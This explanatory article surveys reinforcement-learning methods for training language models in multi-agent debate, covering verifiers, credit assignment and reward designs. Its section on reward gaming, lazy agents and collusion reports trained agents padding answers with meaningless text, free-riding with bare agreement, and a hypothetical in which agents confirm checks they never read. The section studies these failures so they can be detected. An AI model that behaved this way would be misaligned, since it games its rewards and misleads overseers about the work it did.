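# Verifier rewards and influence-aware reward shaping in multi-agent language model debate

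## What debate between language models is, and how reinforcement learning trains it

In multi-agent debate, several language models work on one question together. Each model, called an "agent", answers on its own, then reads what the others wrote and answers again, for a fixed number of turns. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. At first researchers only prompted the models, without training them to debate. Since 2025 they have also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is trained to make higher-reward answers more likely. Most of the difficulty lies in which answers earn the reward, which agents receive it, and what else the agents learn to do to get it.

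Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of debate between language models. Their own definition is that two or more AI agents discuss the same task over several rounds and can oppose each other. This excludes a model that criticises its own answer and a pipeline in which each agent does a different subtask and passes the result along. In 72% of the approaches they counted, every agent reads every other agent's output. Among the approaches that specify how agents reach a final answer, 46% use a majority vote.

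### One debate, step by step

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They illustrate it with a school math problem, which is to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

Two agents answer independently. One sets up the wrong equation, tries a few values and answers 225. The other calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. A program then pastes each agent's answer into the other's prompt and asks for an updated response. In the second turn, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but gets the number of emeralds wrong and answers 560. The second agent keeps 595. In the third turn, both answer 595.

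Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, the method that brought reinforcement learning into this procedure, write it as a recursion. For a question $q$, with $s_{ti}$ the answer of agent $i$ at turn $t$:

$$s_{1i} = \text{LLM}_i(q), \qquad s_{(t+1)i} = \text{LLM}_i\big(q \oplus \text{all answers } s_{t'j} \text{ with } t' \le t\big)$$

The sign $\oplus$ joins texts end to end, so each agent rereads the whole history, its own answers included, before it writes again.

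After the last turn, the agents' answers are counted as votes, so if three agents answer 8, 8 and 12, the team's answer is 8. Park and colleagues score a tie by its expected accuracy. If the gem debate had stopped after two turns, the split between 560 and 595 would have counted as half a correct answer. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave out the vote in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* and measure each agent's last answer separately, because a vote can raise the team's accuracy without any single agent having improved.

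### The other kind of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same name for an older proposal, in which two agents compete before a human judge. Both state an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In one example, the agents are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point where the argument stops, not everything about Alaska and Bali. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and it is meant to let a weak judge oversee stronger systems.

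If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The purpose of a collaborative debate, however, is to move to a better answer.

Opposing agents are rewarded differently from collaborating ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both the author of a mathematical solution and its critic, with a weaker model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times per debate. If six of the eight votes go to the author, the author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and the two rewards always add up to one. Collaborating agents can both earn the full reward for a correct answer, but they can also both be rewarded for the same trick, which an opponent would have had a reason to expose. Opposition does not fully protect against such tricks, and *Humans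 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. In reinforcement learning, that distribution is called the *policy*. The state is the text so far, which in a debate includes the question and the earlier answers. The model usually receives a single reward, when the answer is complete, and the training method has to use that one number to determine which tokens to make more likely.

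A score of 0.6 is good on a hard question and bad on an easy one, so the method compares the score with an expected value. The *value function* estimates the total reward from a given point in the text onwards, and the *advantage* is how much the actual reward exceeds that estimate. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

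Two algorithms dominate this literature, and they differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains a second network to estimate the value function alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, does without that network and so saves memory. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, as

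$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question four times, and one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer gets $+0.58$ and the wrong one gets $-1.73$, so an answer with the rarer outcome changes the model more. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This can easily happen late in a debate, once the agents have converged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation biases the update, which is why a common variant, Dr. GRPO, omits that step. In the first example,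 the advantages would then be $+0.75$ and $-0.25$.

Both algorithms limit how far one update can go. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before. Without some such limit, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the method would make excessively large updates.

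Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move a model a long way, so training also uses a drift penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's probability distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference copy of the model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. MAPoRL subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, whereas GRPO includes it directly in the objective. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is used because it stabilizes learning when the model that supplies the reward is noisy or wrong.

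### Where the score comes from

A *rule-based check* is a program that extracts the final answer, compares it with a known correct one, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It requires the correct answer to every training question, and it doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a correct answer scores 1 even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

A *trained verifier* is a model that reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It works even when the correct answers aren't available, and it can score one wrong answer higher than another. MAPoRL's verifier, for example, gives one wrong answer 0.17 and another 0.09. But the verifier makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning readily trains models to exploit the mistakes that raise their reward.

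Kenton and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost on competition-style mathematics when a language model judge replaces an answer checker. They trained the same starting model with a checker in one set of runs and a weaker language model as judge in another. The judge was prompted rather than specially trained as a verifier, but it is exposed to the same risk. Under the judge, accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The peak with the checker was 77.3%. Adding the adversarial critic to the judge runs raised their peak to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the checker's result, and prevented the later collapse. The gap between rewards on training and held-out questions was wider with the checker than with the judge, so a correct reward signal does not guarantee that what the model learns will carry over to new questions.

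### Several learners at once

*Co-training* means training several agents at the same time, with each adapting to the others. It adds two problems that do not arise when training a single agent.

One is that an agent's best behaviour depends on what its partners do, and the partners keep changing. Park and colleagues show this with a game of two agents and two turns. In each turn an agent either works independently, for a reward $R_{\text{ind}}$, or collaborates, which means offering a partial or exploratory idea that is less likely to be right at once, for a smaller reward $R_{\text{col}}$. If both collaborate in the first turn, each receives 1 in the second. (The description in the main text counts collaborative acts by either agent, but the payoff table in the proof requires both.) An agent whose partner collaborates with probability $\pi$ should collaborate too only if

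$$(1 - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \ \ge\ R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

Suppose $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.5$ and $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$. An agent then benefits from collaborating only if its partner collaborates at least 40% of the time. An agent trained alone with a fixed partner that collaborates 30% of the time correctly learns not to collaborate. Two agents that learn together under the same rewards meet the condition Park and colleagues derive for both to settle on collaboration. This toy model has two actions instead of all possible text, but it shows why training one agent with a frozen partner may fail to produce collaboration. Training is also fragile when the partner changes as it learns. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep their two-player runs stable. They also had to cap the critic's word count because critiques in early runs kept getting longer and won nearly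 every case.

The other problem is *credit assignment*, which means working out which agent, and which step, deserves the reward for a joint result. One of the MAPoRL debates is about how many new limbs a serum produces in fifteen days if it grows an extra arm every three days and an extra leg every five. Three agents answer 2, 12 and 4, all wrong, and the verifier scores them 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09. In the next turn all three answer 8, which is right, and score around 0.84. But two of the wrong first answers contained the correct subtotals, five arms and three legs, and combined them incorrectly. Those answers may have contributed to the later success, or each agent might have found 8 on a second attempt anyway. Measuring an answer's *marginal contribution* would require running the debate again without it, and doing that for every answer takes a lot of compute.

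The simplest per-agent reward is the score of the agent's own answer. This makes it clear who earned each reward, but an agent that supplied useful subtotals still receives only 0.17 if its own answer scores 0.17. A *shared reward* gives every agent the same score for the team's result. Qiao and colleagues add up the correct answers in each turn and have every agent maximise the total. If two of three agents are right, all three receive 2, including the one that was wrong. This rewards agents for helping their partners, but also for having good partners. MAPoRL's influence-aware reward lies between these, averaging the score of an agent's current answer with the scores of all agents' later answers.

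### Reward gaming, lazy agents and collusion

*Reward gaming* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Park and colleagues found that their agents wrote very short answers with hardly any reasoning, so they penalized answers under 50 tokens. On a language-inference task, the agents then used meaningless text to reach the minimum length.

A *lazy agent*, or free-rider in economic terms, contributes little and relies on its partner's work. Qiao and colleagues found that agents trained with a plain multi-agent method gradually began giving replies such as "I agree with the other agent's answer." Under a team reward, an agent that writes this is still rewarded for its partner's correct solution. The shared reward may not be the only cause. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) attributes laziness to the form of GRPO's loss in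 multi-turn exchanges.

*Collusion* means that agents jointly depart from their task or its rules in a way that increases their reward. For example, two agents in a debate might each have to confirm that they have checked the other's working, with a bonus for both when both confirm. Each can learn to confirm without reading. They need no explicit agreement, because each gets more reward when its partner always confirms, so training reinforces confirming in both.

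A single agent can game a reward, and the sign is a score that no longer tracks correctness. A lazy agent contributes nothing, but if its partner keeps working, the team can still give the right answer and earn a perfect score from an accurate check. Collusion takes at least two agents and rewards both. These categories overlap, since approving work without reading it also games a bonus meant for checking, but they call for different tests. Comparing rewards with known answers exposes gaming, and removing an agent to see whether the result changes exposes laziness. The test for collusion is to replace one agent's partner with an agent that really checks and rejects bad work, because blanket approval then no longer earns the bonus.

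## Up to 2024: prompted debate, influence rewards in games, and the first trained pair

### What prompting achieved

In 2023, Du and colleagues tested debate on six tasks, using three copies of ChatGPT and changing only the prompts. On arithmetic expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, a single model got 67.0% right, a majority vote among three answers got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Debate also raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 66.0% to 73.8% on facts in the biographies of computer scientists.

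The arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU test sets had only 100 questions each, so the standard error on a single GSM8K score is about four points. Debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K could easily be chance, though its 13-point lead on arithmetic is less likely to be.

Debate, unlike a vote, can reach an answer that no agent gave at first. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40% the computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download begins again from zero. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Google's Bard answered 100, also wrong, but its working showed that the whole file takes 100 minutes. In the next turn ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 and got 160, the right answer. On 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17.

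More agents and more turns improved results on arithmetic, though the gains stopped after about four rounds. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. With other prompts, the agents gave way quickly and sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### The same number of answers, without the debate

A three-agent debate produces nine responses per question if each agent answers once and revises twice. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote over only three responses. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same model and prompts on all 1,319 test questions, but gave the majority vote as many responses as the debate. A single response was correct 76.7% of the time.

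| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The standard error is now about one point, so the five-point deficit at nine responses is real. The second revision used three more responses per question and did not improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate mostly works as a kind of vote, in which the models choose the winner rather than a count deciding it. Carla's download shows that debate can also correct wrong answers, but on GSM8K such corrections were too rare, or too often cancelled by agents abandoning right answers, to make up for the lost votes. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison with one model on one benchmark.

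They also tested models without a partner. Each model answered, reviewed its own answer for problems, and answered again. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options in this multiple-choice test often look relevant, so asking a model to find problems can push it towards another option. Llama-2 started at 62.0% on GSM8K and fell to between 43.5% and 58.0% after one review, depending on the prompt.

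Huang and colleagues traced several previously reported gains from self-correction to a stopping rule. The earlier experimenters had ended the process as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

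These 2023 models had not been trained to revise their answers, so the result shows a missing skill rather than a fixed limit. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues that improved self-correction with reinforcement learning. Training this skill in a group, however, requires a reward that distinguishes answers that correct a partner from those that mislead it. Researchers had worked on that problem for two decades with much simpler agents.

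### Difference rewards

The oldest of these ideas is to pay each agent the team's result minus the result without that agent:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's result, $z$ is what all the agents did, and $z_{-i}$ is the same without agent $i$. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a *difference reward* this way. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) called an early version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film.

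Agent $i$'s actions cannot change the second term, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's result. A shared reward has the same property, but it also varies with everything the other agents do, so each agent's own effect is hard to detect.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a model of bar attendance. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to attend. A night with $x$ guests is worth $x e^{-x/6}$, which peaks at six guests. Six guests every night would account for only 42 agents, a quarter of the total, so the best arrangement puts six guests on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

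If the agents on each night split its value equally, they move towards emptier nights until about 24 attend each one, and all seven nights are bad. Under the difference reward, an agent in the crowd has no reason to leave. A seventh guest would lower a good night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent's reward for going there would be negative, while one guest more or fewer has almost no effect on a crowd of 132. In a typical run, the weekly total after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with a shared reward and 3.25 with the equal split. The shared reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, over 30 times as long as difference rewards.

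That advantage depends on the number of agents. The shared reward also did well with few agents, and a debate usually has two or three. Removing an agent is also harder in a debate, because one would have to run the debate again, than in the bar problem, where one counts one guest fewer.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Sometimes an agent cannot be absent and has to do something. One can then compare its action with a default action, but the default may be hard to choose, and every comparison needs another simulation. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method known as COMA. During training, one extra network, the *critic*, sees everything and learns to estimate $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, the total reward to expect if the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$. The advantage of agent $a$ is then

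$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

The sum runs over every action agent $a$ could have taken, each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy $\pi^a$, with the other agents' actions $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ held fixed. The agent's own average behaviour now serves as the default. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* had already described a reward of this form, the "aristocrat utility".

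Call the subtracted sum $b$. It does not depend on the action that agent $a$ actually took, so its expected effect on training is zero:

$$\sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\,\nabla \log \pi^a(u')\, b = b\,\nabla \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u') = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

On average, COMA pushes the agents in the same direction as the shared reward would, but with less noise. It helps with credit assignment without changing what the team is rewarded for.

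Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent per unit and a narrow field of view. Over 35 training runs per method, COMA won 87% of battles with three marines and 81% with five, compared with 83% and 71% for the best alternative learning method. COMA also had the highest average among the learning methods in the two other scenarios. In the hardest scenario, which mixed two types of unit, it won 47%, while a hand-written rule (run into range, then all shoot the same enemy) won 63%.

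A StarCraft unit chooses from a short list of actions, so computing the sum takes little compute. A language model has far too many possible answers to sum over, so the sum has to be estimated from a few samples. The group average in GRPO is such an estimate if the group consists of one agent's alternative answers to the same debate history. Counterfactual rewards designed for language models followed in 2026.

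### The social influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the team's result out of the calculation and measured only how much an agent changes what others do. Agent $k$ receives $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is its ordinary reward from the game, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and

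$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\ \Big\|\ p(a_j \mid s_j)\Big]$$

The first distribution describes how likely each of agent $j$'s actions is given what $k$ did. The second is the average over everything $k$ might have done instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero if $k$'s choice made no difference to $j$, and it grows with the size of the change in either direction. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward is the same whether or not the change benefits anyone.

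The influence reward often led to cooperation. Jaques and colleagues tested it in two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest they grow back slowly if the agents pick too many. Ordinary learners ended with a collective reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. With the influence reward, the totals were 190 and 1,073. A version in which each agent predicted the others' moves with its own internal model reached 392 and 588. The previous best method, which penalised unequal rewards, had reached 275 and 750, so each version beat it in only one game. They excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the apples then lasted longer and made the team's total misleadingly high.

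One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going for an apple and to stand still otherwise. It gained influence because agents that couldn't see the apples could infer from its movements whether there were any.

Jaques and colleagues admit that an agent may also influence another in a non-cooperative way. They argue that this problem disappears when the influence travels through messages, because the listener trains only on its own game reward and will learn to ignore a speaker that misleads it. This argument requires a listener that keeps learning and meets the same speaker again, and they acknowledge this limit for one-off encounters. The prompted models in the 2023 debates did not learn from one debate to the next, and they tended to give in.

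### One exchange, three rewards

Suppose agent A writes a solution, agent B reads it, and B's answer is the team's answer. Without A, B is right 70% of the time. A writes a full correct solution 60% of the time, and B is then right 95% of the time. A writes a partial solution 20% of the time, and B is then right 75% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time, A writes a persuasive wrong solution, and B is then right 40% of the time. Overall, B is right 80% of the time with A ($0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.40$).

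| What A writes | B is right | Difference reward | COMA advantage | Social influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 95% | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Partial solution | 75% | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Wrong solution | 40% | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.38 |

The difference reward compares B's accuracy with 70%, its accuracy when A is silent, and COMA compares it with 80%, its average accuracy given A's usual work. The partial solution leaves B's accuracy between the two, so the difference reward is positive and COMA's is negative. The last column is the divergence between B's chances of being right or wrong after reading the text and B's average chances. For the wrong solution it is $0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38$, four times the value for the full solution. The misleading text shifts B furthest from its average because A is usually helpful.

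Adding the task reward helps if its weight is large enough. If A also receives $\alpha$ times B's accuracy, the full solution gets a higher reward than the wrong one only when $\beta$ is below about $1.9\alpha$. In Cleanup, the best setting Jaques and colleagues found for training messages had $\alpha = 0$, so the speakers were trained on influence alone. This worked because the listeners were learning too. The influence-aware reward of 2025 avoids the problem differently, by depending on the quality of the later answers rather than on how much they changed.

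### ACC-Collab: training an actor and a critic

Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe *ACC-Collab* as the first method to jointly train a team of language models to solve problems together. An earlier method, DebateGPT, used debates only to produce training data for a model that then answered alone.

The two agents have different jobs. The *actor* answers the question, the *critic* comments on the answer, and the actor answers again, for five turns. (This critic is a language model that writes feedback, unlike COMA's critic, which outputs estimates of future reward.) Only the actor's last answer counts, which makes it hard to say what a comment in the second turn was worth. Estornell and colleagues score every response $z^{(t)}$, from either agent, by the chance that the discussion will end correctly from there:

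$$r(z^{(t)}, x, y) = \Pr\big[\text{the actor's last answer is } y \ \big|\ x,\, z^{(t)}\big]$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the correct answer. They call this the *partial trajectory reward*. A critic that never gives an answer of its own can still score well, provided the actor does better after reading it.

The estimated reward for a response is the share of correct answers across several simulations of the next turn. This takes less computation than simulating the whole discussion, but it doesn't capture the value of a comment that only helps two turns later.

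Next they need better and worse responses to learn from. Sampling more responses turns up few good ones when the model rarely solves a question, so at each turn they generate three versions of the response. One is natural, one comes from a prompt that gives the correct answer and asks the agent to support it, and one comes from a prompt that gives a wrong answer instead. Suppose the natural response leads to a correct answer in 40% of simulations, the response guided towards the correct answer in 80%, and the one guided away from it in 30%. If a training pair requires a difference of, say, at least 20 points from the natural response, the first guided response and the natural one form a pair, with the guided one preferred. The other guided response lowered the chance by only 10 points, so it doesn't qualify. If it had lowered the chance by at least 20 points, it could have been paired with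 the natural response, with the natural one preferred.

This is close to a difference reward in which the default action is whatever the agent would have written anyway. But the size of the difference decides only whether a pair enters the training set. After that, the agent learns from preferences alone, through *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. In its standard form, for a preferred response $z_+$ and a rejected one $z_-$, training minimises

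$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(z_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_+)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(z_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_-)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, $\lambda$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. The prompt used in training doesn't contain the target answer, so the model has to learn to write the guided response without the guidance.

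The critic trains first, with the actor fixed, and then the actor trains with the new critic fixed. Repeating both steps once gives ACC-Collab+.

### What the trained pair achieved

Estornell and colleagues trained pairs built from Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). They also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. Besides MMLU, the benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), SCIQ (science questions) and ARC (multiple-choice reasoning). Llama-3's accuracies after five turns were as follows.

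| Benchmark | Untrained debate | Trained critic only | Trained actor only | Both trained | Both, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.1% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| MMLU | 63.5% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| BBH | 51.4% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| SCIQ | 92.3% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| ARC | 87.4% | 86.6% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 86.9% |

Across the three models and five benchmarks, the trained pair beat untrained debate in 14 of 15 cases after one training pass. The exception was Gemma-2 on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.0%. The actor seems to have caused the drop, since a trained actor with an untrained critic scored 51.9%, while a trained critic with an untrained actor scored 56.6%. A second pass improved Mistral's accuracy on all five benchmarks, including from 51.9% to 60.1% on BBH, but lowered accuracy in six of the ten cases with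 the other two models. Estornell and colleagues therefore use held-out questions to decide whether to continue training.

Averaged over all 15 cases, untrained debate scores 71.9%, the trained critic with an untrained actor 74.2%, the trained actor with an untrained critic 75.1%, and the fully trained pair 75.6%. Training the actor alone therefore gives most of the improvement. On BoolQ, the trained actor was already more accurate in the first turn, before any critic had commented, so much of what it learned was probably how to answer this kind of question rather than how to collaborate. These averages are only a rough guide, because the untrained baseline is a debate between equals rather than an untrained actor–critic pair.

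The critic did learn something, though, since an untrained actor could improve only through what the critic wrote. Estornell and colleagues report that untrained critics are too agreeable and that trained ones disagree more readily and in more detail. In one example, about a psychology experiment by Aronson and Mills, the actor answers that people who went through a severe initiation liked the group less. The untrained critic agrees and adds a supporting remark, while the trained critic argues for the right answer, that they liked it more. All of the examples begin with a wrong answer from the actor, however, so a critic that objected to everything would look just as good in them. Only the accuracy figures suggest that the trained critic was more selective.

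For each team, GPT-4o also graded the reasoning in 500 discussions that had ended in a correct answer. The grades mostly rose or held steady with training. On BBH, Mistral's went from 53.8% to 81.8% after one pass, while Llama-3's fell from 61.0% to 57.5%, even though its answers had become more accurate.

Each pair was trained and tested on the same benchmark, so it is unknown whether the skill carries over to other kinds of questions. The method also needs the correct answer to every training question, both to guide the responses and to score them. Both agents learn, but they alternate, with one held fixed while the other trains.

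## February 2025: a trained verifier scores every answer, and agents learn to game it

MAPoRL, which Park and colleagues released in February 2025, scores answers with a trained verifier, so its agents can train without the simulations or correct answers that ACC-Collab needs. Training the verifier still requires questions with known answers, but the agents can then practise on questions nobody has answered, such as those people type into a chatbot.

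### How the verifier learns

The verifier is a language model with an extra layer that turns its output into a probability. By default it is Phi-3-mini, the same small Microsoft model that Park and colleagues mostly use for the agents.

They first had this model answer 7,463 GSM8K questions 100 times each, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. For each question they then picked 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions at random. If a question had too few correct solutions, they gave the model a correct example from the dataset to work from, and if it had too few incorrect ones, they told the model to make a trivial error. They did the same for ANLI, a benchmark in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a text, but sampled 50 solutions to each of 10,000 questions and kept ten correct and ten incorrect.

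Without this balancing, a verifier could do well by recognising hard questions and predicting failure whatever the answer. When every question has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the verifier can't predict correctness from the question alone and has to use the answer.

Every token of a solution provides a training example. If a 200-token solution ends correctly, each of its 200 beginnings, from the first token alone to the complete text, gets the label $y = 1$. If it ends incorrectly, they all get $y = 0$. The verifier outputs a value $v$ for each beginning, and training minimises the cross-entropy

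$$-\big(y \log v + (1-y)\log(1-v)\big)$$

which is small when $v$ is close to the label and very large when a confident prediction is wrong. (The formula in the MAPoRL paper lacks the minus sign.)

This loss makes the ideal output a probability. Suppose that a share $p$ of the solutions with a certain beginning end correctly. The average loss for that beginning is $-p\log v - (1-p)\log(1-v)$, and its slope is

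$$-\frac{p}{v} + \frac{1-p}{1-v}$$

The slope is zero only at $v = p$, so if 30% of those solutions end correctly, the best output is 0.3. Park and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible verifier with the lowest possible loss outputs exactly the probability that the final answer is correct, given the text so far. The proof covers solutions like those in the training data and doesn't show that a real verifier reaches that loss.

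Training the verifier on the second half of each solution worked better than training it on the whole solution, probably because right and wrong solutions often begin alike. It also worked better than training on the final answer alone. With scores above 0.5 counted as approval, the trained verifier correctly judged 91% of GSM8K answers and 92% of ANLI answers.

### Scoring and training the agents

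The simplest reward in MAPoRL is the *immediate reward*. For question $q$ and the answer $s_{ta}$ that agent $a$ gives at turn $t$, it is the verifier's score for that answer:

$$R(q, s_{ta}) = \text{Verifier}(q, s_{ta})$$

A debate with two agents and three turns contains six answers. If the only reward came at the end, it would apply to all six. Suppose an agent correctly answered 8 in the first turn, then its partner persuaded it to switch to 6. A low final reward would make both the right answer and the wrong one less likely. Scoring each answer separately gives the 8 a high reward and the switch to 6 a low one. This takes one verifier run per answer and no extra simulations.

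Each agent has a separate policy for each turn, because answering a question for the first time and revising after reading other answers are different tasks. That many full copies of a language model would take too much memory, so Park and colleagues keep the base model frozen and train small sets of additional weights, called *adapters*, each less than 0.2% of the size of the base model. Each policy and each value function has its own adapter.

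PPO makes four passes over each set of debates. To simplify the calculation, the value function takes as input the question and the agent's current answer, but not the earlier answers that the agent read. At the start of a revision, it therefore predicts the same reward whether the agent has just read a nearly complete solution or nonsense. Part of the agent's advantage is then due to its partner.

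The drift penalty is small compared with the verifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1. Its weight is 0.0002, so a 200-token answer that diverges from the reference model by 0.5 units of Kullback–Leibler divergence at every token loses 0.02. The format penalties are much larger. An answer that never ends properly or has no final answer in a marked box scores −10.

Park and colleagues also train the agents on questions that the verifier was not trained on, so that the agents do not overfit to the verifier. For mathematics, they use 12,800 questions from TinyGSM, a synthetic extension of GSM8K, and for ANLI, another 12,800 questions from ANLI itself.

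### What a 9% error rate means

How reliable the verifier's approval is depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose the verifier rejects 9% of right answers and accepts 9% of wrong ones. Park and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so the equal error rates are an assumption. An untrained Phi-3-mini solves about 61% of GSM8K questions, or 610 out of 1,000. The verifier approves 555 of those right answers and 35 of the 390 wrong ones, so about 94% of the answers it approves are right.

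On harder questions, where the agent is right only 10% of the time, the verifier approves 91 of 100 right answers and 81 of 900 wrong ones. Now only about 53% of approved answers are right, although the verifier is no worse.

The balanced training set has a similar effect on individual scores. Half of the verifier's training solutions to each question were right, so even an ideal score equals the probability that an answer is right only if right and wrong answers are equally common. A score of 0.84 corresponds to odds of 5.25 to 1. If an agent solves 61% of such questions, multiplying those odds by the agent's own odds of 61 to 39 gives a probability of 89%. If it solves only 10%, the same score gives a probability of 37%.

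This doesn't necessarily push training in the wrong direction. If the errors are random and each score is 1 or 0, a right answer earns 0.91 on average and a wrong one 0.09, however hard the question. The difference of 0.82 is somewhat smaller than a perfect verifier's 1, but it still favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random ones mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, a model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Some models tolerate fewer errors, and one collapsed at an error rate of 30%.

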